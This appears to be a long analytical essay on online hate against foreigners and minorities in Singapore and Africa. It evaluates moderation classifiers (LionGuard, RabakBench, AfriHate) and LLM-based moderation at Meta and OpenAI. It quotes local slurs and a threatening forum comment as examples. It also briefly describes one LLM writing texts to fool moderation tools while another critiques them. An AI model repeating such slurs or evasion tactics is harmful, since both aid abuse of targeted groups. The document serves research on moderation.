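The accusations depended strongly on the target. Economic accusations, such as taking jobs, appeared in 36% of the hate against Indian professionals and 35% of that against migrant workers. The most common accusations against mainland Chinese were about crime and safety. Religious accusations appeared in 63% of the hate against Christians and 38% of that against Muslims. Hostility to Chinese Singaporeans was most often about political power.

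Moral language varied much less. The most common kind in all three languages treated a group as impure or degrading, and it appeared in 55% of hateful comments in English, 59% in Chinese and 75% in Malay. Language about loyalty and betrayal came next. Complaints about fairness or cheating appeared in at most 23%, which is surprising given how often people accused migrants of taking jobs.

Ferrara concludes that a tool trained to recognise accusations should work across languages better than one trained on lists of target groups. The idea is worth testing, but the evidence for it is weaker than the drop from 0.25 to 0.07 suggests. One model produced all the labels, and it used machine translations of the Chinese and Malay comments. Translation into English may remove some of the differences in moral tone that the comparison was meant to detect. The model also applied the contempt label to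 94% to 96% of the comments in every language, so that label could not vary much between languages even if people's feelings did.

### A trade pact as an insult

Critics of the Comprehensive Economic Cooperation Agreement (CECA) blame it for bringing in Indian professionals who compete with Singaporeans for jobs. *LionGuard* (2024), a paper on a moderation tool for Singapore, quotes a HardwareZone comment from August 2020 telling any "ceca" to keep quiet or get hit by Singaporeans. The comment is a threat, but it is in Singlish, and a tool built only for standard English would probably detect just a trade acronym and some unknown words.

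*LionGuard* defines "CECA" as a slur for people of Indian nationality, while RabakBench's glossary, published the following year, defines it as a slur for people of Indian descent. The later definition makes the word racist rather than xenophobic and extends it to Indian Singaporeans. Both definitions come from work on moderation tools for Singapore, so the difference probably reflects how people use the word, and commenters who write it under a stranger's photograph rarely know the person's nationality.

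Almost all the hate against Indian professionals in Ferrara's data (98%) also opposed immigration, as did 99% of that against migrant workers and 59% of that against mainland Chinese. Only 5% of all the hateful comments were hostile to the establishment, and those that opposed immigration were somewhat less likely than the others to be so. This suggests that the hate is not mainly anger at the government that sets immigration policy, which weakens the defence many commenters offered in June 2026, that they objected to a policy. However, Ferrara's rules had already excluded comments that only criticised policy, so the figures cover comments that went further, not all complaints about CECA.

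Worry about jobs gives anti-Indian posts an audience. In *Singapore's ban on anti-Indian posts exposes threat of race 'weaponisation'* (Iau, 2026), the political scientist Chong Ja Ian said outsiders were exploiting unease about people from India "coming over to take local jobs". *Behind the anti-Indian posts* (Hamzah, 2026) reports that some pages mixed these posts with clickbait. People may therefore have followed the pages for other reasons.

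### Which hateful comments get a response

Hateful comments on Facebook drew fewer reactions than neutral comments about the same groups. Ferrara compared the two within 1,033 threads that contained both, so the subject, page and date were the same. Hateful comments were 5.6 percentage points less likely to get any engagement.

Hateful comments about foreigners were more likely to get engagement than other kinds of hate. After allowing for language, month and the length of the comment and thread, a hateful comment about Indian professionals had about seven times the odds of getting any engagement as one about Muslims. The odds were also relatively high for hate against mainland Chinese and migrant workers, and lowest for hate against religious groups.

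The engagement data don't distinguish readers who liked a comment from readers who replied to condemn it, so foreigners may just be the subject people argue about most. They may also be the subject on which people feel freest to agree in public, as the milder official response to xenophobic comments in 2011 and 2012 would suggest. Either way, more people probably see these comments, because platforms tend to promote posts that get reactions. A moderation team that could review only part of its queue and wanted to reduce how much hate people see would have a reason to start with hate against foreigners.

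### No visible spikes

Ferrara found no significant rise in hateful comments in the week around any of ten shocking events in 2025, either in total or against the groups involved. For six of the events, the table shows the number of hateful comments about those groups and the number expected in an ordinary week.

| Event | Groups concerned | Found | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink Dot, an LGBTQ rally | LGBTQ people | 23 | 11 |
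| Ministerial statement on race and religion | Malays, Muslims, Chinese, Indians | 35 | 24 |
| General election polling day | Indian professionals, migrant workers, mainland Chinese | 21 | 15 |
| Rebuttal of falsehoods about CECA | Indian professionals | 7 | 4 |
| Parcel of pork at a mosque | Muslims | 6 | 9 |
| Arrest over a planned attack on a mosque | Muslims, Malays | 7 | 11 |

The result rules out a large general surge with some confidence, but a rise of a third could have gone unnoticed because there were so few hateful comments. An ordinary week had about 64 in total, and the test had at least an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if it was around 53% (34 extra comments) or more. For a single group, the rise would have to be larger still. Anti-LGBTQ comments doubled around Pink Dot, and even that wasn't statistically significant.

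It also doesn't settle what happened in 2026. AsiaOne's *Shanmugam on racist comments amid Nepal floods, funding for Air India* (2026) reported that the minister K. Shanmugam described "very nasty, racist comments" after news of the floods and an announcement about funding for Air India. Those comments were real, but nobody has published a count that would show whether there was more hate that week or whether the usual amount appeared under more shocking news. The second possibility gets too little attention. Thirty hateful comments that would attract little notice over a week of ordinary news can become a national story when they appear under a report about missing people.

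### How far to trust the labels

Ferrara first tested eight language models on 211 difficult comments that people had already labelled. Phi-4 did best, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.42. Kappa is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For example, if chance alone would produce 50% agreement and they agree on 71% of comments, kappa is (71 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50), or 0.42.

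The models differed most in how much hate they detected. Mistral's model found 25% of the hateful comments, and 70% of the comments it flagged were hateful. Google's Gemma found 84%, but only 43% of the comments it flagged were hateful. This implies that Gemma flagged more than five times as many comments as Mistral's model did from the same set. A ministry or newspaper that switched from Mistral's model to Gemma could therefore report a fivefold rise in hate when there had been none. Size didn't help much. Phi-4 beat a model five times as large, though Ferrara ran the larger one in a compressed form.

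On a more typical sample of 89 comments, Phi-4's labels matched a human's far more closely (kappa 0.91). Agreement was perfect in English, but kappa was 0.89 in Chinese and 0.65 in Malay. Malay also had the fewest hateful comments, so its results are the least reliable. When Ferrara compared labels based on the original Chinese and Malay comments with labels based on translations, kappa was 0.56.

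Nearly all the Chinese and Malay comments came from Facebook, while those from Reddit and YouTube were mostly in English, so some of what looks like a difference between English and Malay speakers may be a difference between Reddit's users and Facebook's. Ferrara repeated the main comparisons with a second model, Qwen, and found similar patterns, but using another model can't correct for problems in the source material.

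### What sets off a quarrel in Singapore and New York

Chong and Kwak (2022), in *Understanding Toxicity Triggers on Reddit in the Context of Singapore*, looked at what came just before hostile comments. They collected 643,913 comments posted on Reddit's r/singapore between January and July 2021 and scored them for toxicity with Perspective. About 3.2% scored 0.8 or more, which they counted as toxic. The share was similar on r/nyc, the New York forum, at 2.6%.

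This figure can't be compared with the 0.7% for hateful tweets, because toxicity includes plain rudeness. It is also a rough estimate. On 200 comments labelled by people living in Singapore, Perspective had an accuracy of 94% and an F1 score of 0.6, so it correctly identified about nine toxic comments and made about twelve mistakes. Three open classifiers that had done well on Jigsaw's data did much worse, with F1 scores below 0.3.

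The researchers define a trigger as a harmless comment that gets at least two toxic replies. They found 1,135 triggers on r/singapore and trained a language model to tell them from other comments. They used SHAP, which works by hiding words, to see which words most affected the model's classifications. Then they read the comments containing the top 500 words and sorted them by subject.

Covid-19 set off quarrels in both r/singapore and r/nyc. Other triggers in r/singapore included racism and xenophobia, elitism in schools, mental health, scams, bad customer service, and petty misbehaviour such as hoarding groceries. Quarrels about schools sometimes turned to race, through arguments over "Chinese privilege". In r/nyc, the other triggers were elections, protests against large companies, political memes and investments. The two forums shared only 5% of their top 200 trigger words and 30% of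 their top 1,000.

Chong and Kwak take the small overlap as proof that triggers differ between Western and Asian communities, but I doubt it proves that much. The top words for Singapore include "chad", "uefa", "robbie" and "opium", which seem to reflect what happened to be in the news during those seven months. Two models trained on different months of r/singapore might also have produced quite different lists, and the study doesn't make that comparison. The subjects are more convincing evidence of a difference than the words, though one forum can't represent Asia or another the West.

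Toxicity scores can mislead anyone who uses them to measure hostility between ethnic groups. In the category of racism and xenophobia, the triggers were mostly reports of a person or organisation behaving in a racist or xenophobic way, and the toxic replies attacked whoever was responsible. Some of the toxicity around race on r/singapore therefore came from people who were angry about racism. A moderator who saw only the scores could easily remove their comments instead of the racist ones.

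## Classifiers built for one country's languages, from 2023

A moderation tool recognises hostile words only if it was trained on examples of their use, and many that appear in posts from Singapore are rare in general tools' training data. "Tiong" is a derogatory word for people from China. "Yalam", sometimes an insult to Malays, is "Malay" spelled backwards. Writers also mix languages within a single word, as in "chionging", which adds an English ending to the Mandarin word for rushing. A word's meaning can also vary within one country. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of *aboki*, which means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south.

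Since 2023, teams in several countries have trained classifiers on local posts. Singapore's government has built two, and *TWGuard* (2026) applies a similar idea to Taiwan.

### How LionGuard works

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, built LionGuard mainly to check what chatbots write. But it trained the tool on forum comments, so LionGuard also shows how much local data helps in classifying forum posts.

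*LionGuard* started with 8.9 million comments from 2020 to 2023, taken from Singapore subreddits and from Eat-Drink-Man-Woman, a HardwareZone board notorious for xenophobia and misogyny. Few of the comments were harmful, partly because moderators had already removed the worst. The researchers therefore took 69,000 comments from threads that covered controversial topics or contained words such as "ceca" and "foreign", and another 69,000 at random from the rest.

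Next, the team combined the categories of existing tools with Singapore's internet codes of practice to draw up a list of seven risks: hateful, harassing, toxic, violent and sexual content, and content encouraging self-harm or public harm. "Hateful" covered race, religion, nationality and caste, among other characteristics.

LLMs then labelled the comments. Their instructions explained Singlish slang, gave labelled examples and required a reason for each decision. The team tried four models on 200 difficult comments and dropped Meta's Llama 2 because it flagged nearly everything. For example, it flagged a comment about po chai pills, a stomach remedy, as a possible reference to sexual enhancement drugs. The other three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, labelled all 138,000 comments. To train the classifier that separates safe from unsafe comments, the team used only the 72% that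 all three labelled the same way.

The classifier itself is small. An existing model first turns each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. LionGuard multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x's are the numbers in the embedding, the w's are their weights, and b is a constant. The training method, ridge regression, keeps both the squared errors and the weights small so that a few odd comments can't distort the classifier. It did about as well as more complicated methods.

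The team compared the tools by the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure close to average precision.

| Tool | Unsafe comments | Hateful comments |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| OpenAI | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| Perspective | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| LlamaGuard (Meta) | 0.46 | 0.19 |

At a threshold of 0.5, LionGuard caught 81% of the unsafe comments and OpenAI's service caught 56%. LionGuard also flagged more safe comments, and 63% of its flags were correct, compared with 74% of OpenAI's.

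The comparison favours LionGuard because the same three LLMs labelled both the training and the test comments. Another classifier lost points whenever its label differed from theirs, even if its label was correct. The result for hateful comments is also uncertain, because the LLMs labelled only 537 of the 138,000 comments hateful, and the test set, 15% of the total, contained about 80 of those.

### What LionGuard 2 changed

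*LionGuard 2* describes the second version, which covers Chinese, Malay and, less fully, Tamil, as well as English and Singlish. Its training set is much smaller, at 26,207 texts. About 78% are forum comments, and most of the rest come from public English datasets. An LLM also rewrote some 2,000 comments as questions to a chatbot.

Almost none of these texts are entirely in Chinese, Malay or Tamil. The tool can still classify text in those languages because it uses a multilingual embedding model from OpenAI, so training on Singlish partly carries over. Translating the training comments didn't help. A version trained only on Singlish had an F1 score of 51 on one Tamil test, and adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil comments to the training data lowered the score to 23. The team suspects that the translations lost some of the hostility or misread the context.

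A small neural network replaced the ridge regression. For hateful content it gives two probabilities, one that a text is at least discriminatory and another that it calls for harm or exclusion. The second can't exceed the first. In an invented example, "Malays are always late" might score 0.8 and 0.1. The network is 3.2 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can retrain it in about a minute. The team also spent 16 hours training a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, which scored four points higher than the small network on one Singlish test and slightly lower on another.

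The best evidence for training on local data comes from an experiment in which the team changed only the training texts. Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 score of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for public English datasets alone. Adding the English datasets to the Singaporean comments raised the score only slightly, to 81.5.

The team compared LionGuard 2 with its predecessor and six other tools on 17 datasets, 13 of them local. LionGuard 2 came first on 12, including every test in Singlish, Chinese and Malay. The table shows the F1 scores for the other five.

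| Dataset | LionGuard 2 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| RabakBench, Tamil | 66.6 | 73.4 (Google) |
| SGHateCheck, Tamil | 64.5 | 75.3 (Microsoft) |
| SGToxicGuard, Tamil | 71.5 | 87.6 (Meta) |
| BeaverTails, English | 73.7 | 76.4 (Amazon) |
| OpenAI's moderation test, English | 70.5 | 82.2 (Meta) |

LionGuard 2 scored 98.8 on SGHateCheck's Singlish sentences. The published results don't break this score down by sentence type, so they don't directly show how the tool handles counter-speech, the main weakness of the LLMs that Ng and colleagues tested.

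Native speakers also wrote 391 deliberately tricky cases in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. LionGuard 2 did best in Chinese and Malay but judged only 41% of the Tamil cases correctly. Microsoft's service judged 67% correctly, although a tool that flagged every Tamil case would have done equally well. The local tool therefore works worst in Tamil, whose speakers in Singapore belong to one of the country's most frequently attacked minorities.

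LionGuard 2 runs on a government platform as a filter for chatbots and other text services. GovTech has published the model for research and public-interest use only, so a commercial forum can't simply adopt it. HardwareZone has its own classifier, trained on its moderators' judgments.

### How the team built RabakBench

RabakBench, also from GovTech and the Singapore University of Technology and Design, is named after a local word for "extreme". It contains 1,341 Singlish texts, each with Chinese, Malay and Tamil translations. Some are forum comments, and others are comments rewritten as requests to a chatbot. For the rest, Chua and colleagues had one LLM write texts to fool a moderation tool while another criticised its attempts. A person discarded results that made no sense or didn't sound Singaporean.

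To choose LLMs as annotators, the team had six people label 50 texts. It then set aside one person at a time and checked whether an LLM agreed with the other five at least as well as that person did. The three LLMs that did best, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, labelled the whole collection by majority vote. Their agreement with the human consensus averaged a kappa of 0.70.

Language professionals produced 20 sample translations for each language, and an LLM used these as examples when translating the rest. On a five-point scale, readers gave the machine translations 4.1 in Malay and 3.8 in Chinese but only 2.5 in Tamil. Singlish slang often has no Tamil equivalent. If a moderation tool scores low on the Tamil text, poor translation may therefore be as much the reason as any weakness in the tool.

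The table gives F1 scores for six of the 13 tools that Chua and colleagues tested. The first four score columns cover any harmful content, and the last covers only discriminatory or hateful content in Singlish.

| Tool | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Hateful, Singlish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 38 | 50 | 24 | 1 | 16 |
| Amazon | 67 | 1 | 18 | 1 | 71 |
| WildGuard | 79 | 69 | 39 | 2 | – |
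| LlamaGuard 4 (Meta) | 61 | 54 | 66 | 74 | 50 |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 79 | 82 | 84 | 83 | 36 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 82 | 87 | 82 | 77 | 60 |

Several moderation tools work in one language and fail almost completely in another. Amazon's, for example, doesn't support Malay or Tamil. A forum that used it would catch much of the hostility in Singlish but almost none in Tamil, and a score averaged across languages would not show the difference.

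The ranking also changes when only hateful content counts. Among the tools that *LionGuard 2* compares with its own, Amazon's has the lowest average across the four languages but the best score for hateful content in Singlish. Qwen3Guard has the highest average but one of the worst scores for hateful content, partly because of how the team matched categories. Its label "unethical acts" counted as hateful, insulting and socially unacceptable at once, so a correctly flagged insult could become a false positive for hate. The paper reports a score of 72.6 for its own tool on hateful content in the same texts, only just ahead of Amazon's.

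High scores for harmful content in general mean less than they seem to. About 76.6% of the texts are harmful, so a tool that flagged everything would have a precision of 76.6% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 score of

2 × 0.766 × 1 ÷ (0.766 + 1) = 0.867, or 86.7.

No tool in the study averaged that high. A low score shows that a tool misses a lot, but an F1 score in the eighties is no evidence that it lets harmless Singlish through.

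RabakBench also gives LionGuard 2 two advantages over its rivals. The team wrote the hardest texts to defeat five existing tools, including those from Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not LionGuard 2. The three LLMs that labelled RabakBench had also labelled LionGuard 2's training data, under nearly the same instructions, so some of its lead comes from having learned to match those LLMs' labels.

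### Fifteen African languages

AfriHate covers tweets from 2012 to 2023 in 15 languages, including Amharic, Oromo, Tigrinya, Somali, Swahili, Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Zulu. Ordinary crowdsourcing sites have few or no annotators for these languages, so Muhammad and colleagues recruited and trained native speakers to label the tweets and put one in charge of each language. They also asked social media influencers to have their followers suggest hateful words to search for.

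At least three annotators labelled most tweets as hateful, abusive or neutral. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.46 in Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 in Kinyarwanda and Zulu. In those last two languages, annotators had first picked out tweets that seemed hateful or abusive, which probably made the rest of the work easier.

Annotators also recorded whether hate was about ethnicity, politics, gender, disability, religion or something else, but they had no option for nationality. One Zulu tweet warned dark-skinned people who watch "foreigner movies" to keep away from eThekwini, the municipality that includes Durban. The dataset labels this tweet as ethnic hate, so nobody can use these labels to measure how much of South Africa's hate is xenophobic.

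The team built the best classifier by taking a language model already trained on text in all 15 languages and training it further on all the datasets together. Its average F1 score was 78. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 62 when given only definitions and about 71 when also given 20 labelled local tweets, which narrowed the gap from 16 points to 7.

For the hateful tweets alone, the result depends on the language. The table compares the two models' F1 scores in nine of the languages, with GPT-4o using 20 examples.

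| Language | Locally trained model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Tigrinya | 85 | 64 |
| Oromo | 80 | 73 |
| Zulu | 80 | 68 |
| Amharic | 78 | 68 |
| Hausa | 73 | 41 |
| Xhosa | 72 | 38 |
| Algerian Arabic | 56 | 71 |
| Somali | 33 | 45 |
| Yoruba | 12 | 53 |

Muhammad and colleagues suggest prompting an LLM for languages with few hateful training examples, such as Yoruba. But the local model did well in Zulu and Xhosa, which also had few, so scarcity alone can't explain how well it performs.

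Facebook reportedly lacked classifiers for Amharic and Oromo during part of Ethiopia's war. AfriHate needed only about 5,000 labelled tweets in each language, or some 20,000 judgments, compared with more than a million judgments for Wulczyn and colleagues' English dataset. So few labels are enough because language models have already learned the language, though these models were less developed when the war began. Even so, the figures suggest that a company of Facebook's size could have afforded the labelling.

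Muhammad and colleagues found the tweets in AfriHate largely through keywords. Tonneau and colleagues showed that tools that do well on such collections tend to do far worse on randomly sampled posts. Muhammad and colleagues warn against using models trained on AfriHate to remove posts automatically, and they want a native or near-native speaker to check the results.

*Assessing the Level of Toxicity Against Distinct Groups in Bangla Social Media* (Moin, Debnath and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller project, which collected 3,100 toxic Bengali comments by hand. Of these, 800 were against migrants, including some about Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. Three students and one expert labelled the comments, and none of them had ties to the migrant or Indigenous groups under attack. The best model identified the target correctly 89% of the time, but rated the severity of anti-migrant comments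 correctly only 56% of the time. Because all the comments are toxic, the 89% doesn't show whether the model can distinguish a hostile comment about migrants from a harmless one.

### Blind spots in labels made by LLMs

Using LLMs as annotators is cheap, but a classifier trained on their labels will reproduce their mistakes. Keeping only the comments that three models label the same way removes errors made by just one model, but not errors all three share. It also discards the comments they label differently, which probably include many of the allusions a local tool most needs to learn.

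GovTech's team checked the LLMs' labels for the first LionGuard by having 95 people label 11,997 of the comments, with three people per comment. All three agreed on whether a comment was safe only 53% of the time. When the people were unanimous about whether a comment was hateful and the LLMs were too, their answers matched 98.3% of the time. This is weak evidence that the labels were right, because hateful comments were so rare that an annotator who always answered "not hateful" would have matched the LLMs about 99.6% of the time. Of the people labeling, 89% were Chinese and 3% Indian, so if comments were assigned at random, about nine in ten had no Indian annotator.

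The builders concede that they can't guarantee the labels are accurate, but argue that people disagree too much to be a better standard and that LLMs with good instructions apply a definition more consistently. The argument for consistency is reasonable, but the labels can still be wrong if a model misreads an allusion the same way each time.

Chua and colleagues point to the human checks at each stage of RabakBench, but those checks missed an inconsistency. The team criticises moderation tools for treating talk of jumping onto the metro track as a sign of self-harm, when Singaporeans often say it just to express frustration. Yet the instructions for the team's own LLM annotators give almost the same phrase as an example of suicidal thinking.

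### Ageing slang, official definitions and money

The builders' answer to changing slang is to update the glossary in the instructions, have the LLMs label new comments and retrain the classifier. Retraining is quick, but someone first has to notice the new word. The first LionGuard's team found controversial threads partly by searching for words it already knew, which is a poor way to find new ones. Disguised spellings are less of a problem. When the team added random typos to RabakBench's Singlish texts, LionGuard 2's F1 score fell by 1.5 points and that of OpenAI's service by about 12.

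A government's tool also applies that government's definitions, which can change between versions. The first version of LionGuard included nationality and sexual orientation in its definition of hate. The second omits both, so the same attack on gay people, or on foreigners in general, may have been "hateful" under the first version and an "insult" under the second.

Comments that fit the definitions can also criticize the government. The instructions for the first LionGuard include a comment, labelled hateful, that Indian workers succeed in Singapore only because "our gahmen close 1 eye to their unfair hiring" ("gahmen" is Singlish for government). The comment disparages Indians as a group, but it also complains about official policy. A classifier trained on many such labels could start flagging complaints about policy that contain no insult.

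The builders reply that every moderation tool has its own categories and that users can match theirs to those of other systems. They encourage others to write category lists for their own purposes. GovTech publishes the model and its instructions but keeps the full training data private, citing privacy and copyright, so outsiders can't check how it labelled individual forum comments.

Unlike Singapore, speakers of many other languages can't pay for such work. AfriHate depended on the Lacuna Fund, whose founders include the Rockefeller Foundation and Google's charitable arm. It also depended on Twitter's free access for academics, which has since ended, so updating the collection would be harder than creating it. Money doesn't guarantee an improvement. Ng and colleagues found that further training on local posts made the open LLMs they tested worse in some languages.

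### Have general models caught up?

General models now detect harmful content in Singapore's languages roughly as well overall as LionGuard 2. On RabakBench, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard average about 82, while LionGuard 2 averages about 80 in its own paper. Both general models score higher in Tamil. LionGuard 2 still leads in Singlish, especially on hateful content, where it scores 73 and gpt-oss-safeguard scores 60, though RabakBench gives LionGuard 2 some advantages.

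OpenAI's model, which follows written rules, also had local help, because Chua and colleagues gave it RabakBench's own definitions. A general model can thus replace the local classifier while local people still write the rules and check the results.

LionGuard 2 does less well outside the material it was built for. In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) tested it on requests to chatbots that require knowledge of Southeast Asian cultures. On the harder set, in the region's languages, it scored 42 out of 100, compared with 48 for Qwen3Guard and 62 for their own tool, SEA-Guard. LionGuard 2 doesn't cover some of these languages, such as Thai and Burmese, but it also scored lower than both other tools in English. The team trained SEA-Guard on about 870,000 examples per language, all written by LLMs. Native speakers who checked a sample found about 8% of it both poorly written and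 poorly labelled.

In African languages, general-purpose models now do much better than ready-made moderation tools. *AfriGuard* (2026) tested how well both identify the kind of harm in a text, across ten languages. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5 had the highest average F1 score, 54, while none of the specialised safety classifiers scored above 33. Nearly every model did better on English translations of the same texts. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), which uses older models, likewise finds the weakest results in languages with little data, such as Wolof.

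Those specialised classifiers were mostly built for English or for many languages at once, so a general model that beats them may not beat one trained on local posts. AfriHate made that comparison for hate speech, but the strongest LLM it tested was GPT-4o, from 2024. Given 20 examples, GPT-4o came within 7 points of the local model, and newer LLMs may well have overtaken the local model in some languages.

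## Large language models as moderators and the end of Perspective API

A forum that uses gpt-oss-safeguard, the OpenAI model that did well on RabakBench, writes its rules in ordinary words and gives them to the model along with each post. In 2026 Meta began moving Facebook and Instagram towards moderation by LLMs. On 31 December Jigsaw will shut down Perspective, for years the standard toxicity scorer.

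### How a model applies a written policy

The developers of a conventional classifier label thousands of posts under a policy. The classifier learns the policy only indirectly, from what the posts labelled unsafe have in common, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. To change a rule, the developers have to retrain the classifier.

The newer model takes the policy and the post together, writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. A Singaporean forum might give it this invented policy:

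> Remove posts that insult or exclude people for their ethnicity, nationality or migrant status, even if the writer is wrong about who they are. Treat "CECA" as an insult when it refers to a person. Allow criticism of immigration policy. Allow posts that quote an insult in order to object to it.

Under this policy, the model should flag "Another CECA talent, what a surprise" when it is posted below a report about a bank manager with an Indian name, and pass "Scrap CECA", which is about a treaty. If commenters switch to a new word, the forum can add it to the policy, and the change applies from the next post. A trained classifier such as LionGuard 2 would first need labelled posts that contain the new word.

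The forum can also supply context. OpenAI's model accepts whole conversations, so the forum could submit "No, they are not our own" together with the news from Nepal above it.

More context doesn't always help. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) tested four LLMs on English hate speech and found that adding stated or implied signs of the speaker's ethnicity reversed some of their classifications. How often this happened depended on the kind of sign, the size of the model and the ethnicity. A few of these reversals may have been correct, since a slur can mean something different when a member of the group uses it, but a forum can't rely on that. Giving the model the thread without the writer's ethnicity seems safer, although dialect can still reveal it.

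The main drawback is the time and computing power required. OpenAI warns that its model needs too much of both to run easily on everything a platform publishes. In some of the company's own product launches, this kind of checking used as much as 16% of all the computing power. OpenAI therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the content they select to the reasoning model.

For hate speech, that first step limits what the second can achieve:

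overall recall = share of hateful posts passed on × share of those that the LLM catches.

Tonneau and colleagues found that the 3.2% of tweets the best classifier scored highest contained about half of all the hateful tweets. A forum that sent only those to an LLM would miss the other half even if the LLM made no mistakes. The missed tweets would probably include many allusions, which older classifiers tend to score low but an LLM might have understood given the thread. Sending the LLM more posts addresses this but costs the forum more.

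OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate than an LLM given a policy. On the company's 2022 moderation test, both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 score of 82.9, compared with 79.8 for the much larger GPT-5 Thinking, according to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*. On a set of requests to a chatbot, the smaller version scored 79.9 and the larger 79.3. A forum with little money could therefore reasonably start with the smaller version, though neither test measures how well it would judge quarrels about foreigners.

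Long policies can also cause problems. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) found that when they combined all their safety rules in one instruction, the model they tested gave low-confidence scores to every text. They also tested OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's Llama Guard, which averaged an F1 score of 0.92 on sentences written by a language model, but only 0.77 and 0.74 on human-labelled posts merged from ten collections. Part of that drop comes from the labels. For example, both services passed a tweet about eating yellow snow as a child, which the merged collection labels "unsafe".

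### Which platforms have switched

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. The new tools are built on LLMs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that LLMs had already replaced half of all requests for human review. For some types of content, Meta wanted them to handle 90% of tasks by the end of the year.

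People at Meta still write the rules and decide the hardest cases, such as final appeals against losing an account. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises that a model will take over only where it has consistently outperformed the existing system. The old systems covered about 80 languages, and Meta says the new ones cover languages spoken by 98% of people online.

That promise matters a great deal in countries like Ethiopia, where Facebook reportedly had no hate speech classifier for the two main languages when war broke out. But a model can process text in a language and still classify it badly. The early results Meta published alongside the promise cover scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, but not hate speech, and give no figures for individual languages.

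In November, Meta employees told *The Guardian* that the systems often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts they shouldn't have. Some teams had shrunk by half. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, also quotes Meta's reply that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes on average than human reviewers and found 10% more violations.

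Both accounts could be true. Suppose that 1% of all mistakes concern posts in one small language. If mistakes there doubled while those in every other language fell by 14%, the total would still fall by about 13%:

(0.99 × 0.86) + (0.01 × 2) = 0.87.

Meta could settle the question by publishing its error rates for each language.

*Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, published by APC, an association of internet rights groups, notes that the 8,000 jobs Meta cut in May included some in the teams that deal with hate speech and incitement. APC fears that online abuse will lead to offline persecution, as it has before. Past cases support this fear, but they involved too few reviewers and poor software, so they can't show whether the new software is better.

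The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has had confidential access to the new system. It thinks the system could reduce wrongful removals, give users clearer explanations and improve moderation in languages with little data, but it worries about bias, coded language and how the system would perform in a crisis. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board announced a study in October and asked the public for evidence, including on languages with little data.

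Smaller platforms can download an open model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, Llama Guard or Google's ShieldGemma, all of which take their rules from a prompt. Discord helped test gpt-oss-safeguard before its release, but that doesn't mean it uses the model on live posts. Forums can share policies as well as models. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), for example, OpenAI released ready-made rules for protecting teenagers. People in one country could publish a policy on racism and xenophobia in the same way, and people in another could change the list of slurs.

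### The same sentence about seven groups

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested whether LLMs apply one standard to all groups by changing only the group named in a sentence. It used the 421 HateCheck templates that exist for all seven of HateCheck's groups, 325 hateful and 96 harmless. In September 2026, the researchers ran these templates through four inexpensive models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Each model had to return a label, a confidence score and a short reason. At first, the researchers did not give the models a definition of hate speech.

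All four models scored very high on the usual measure, balanced accuracy, with results between 0.953 and 0.966 on the whole of HateCheck. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful sentences and the share of harmless sentences that a model labels correctly.

To look behind that figure, Wang and Song calculated each group's excess error:

Δ_g = (1 ÷ |T|) × Σ_t [e_tg − (1 ÷ 6) × Σ_h≠g e_th].

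Here *T* is the set of templates, and e_tg is 1 if the model mislabels template *t* when the template names group *g*, and 0 otherwise. The inner sum adds the errors for the other six groups. For each template, the formula subtracts the other groups' average error from group *g*'s error, then averages these differences across all templates.

Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" harmless, but labelled the sentence hateful for every other group. That template gives these values:

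| Group named | Error | Average error of the other six | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Immigrants | 0 | 1/6 | −0.17 |
| Each of the other five groups | 0 | 1/6 | −0.17 |

Across all 325 hateful templates, Hy4's miss rate for hate against women was 8.3 percentage points above its average for the other groups, or about 27 more missed sentences. DeepSeek's gap for women was 4.4 points. Hy4 also missed more hate against immigrants, by 2.9 points, or about nine sentences. This slightly understates the gap for immigrants, because the comparison average includes Hy4's many errors about women. The other three models showed no clear gap for immigrants.

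The models' reasons suggest that they sometimes mistook an attack on a group for dislike of an individual. Hy4 attributed the sentence about women to "personal dislike" of one individual, but called the same words about trans people an attack on a group. Its reasons differed in this way in 22 of the 30 templates that it missed only for women, or for women and some other groups.

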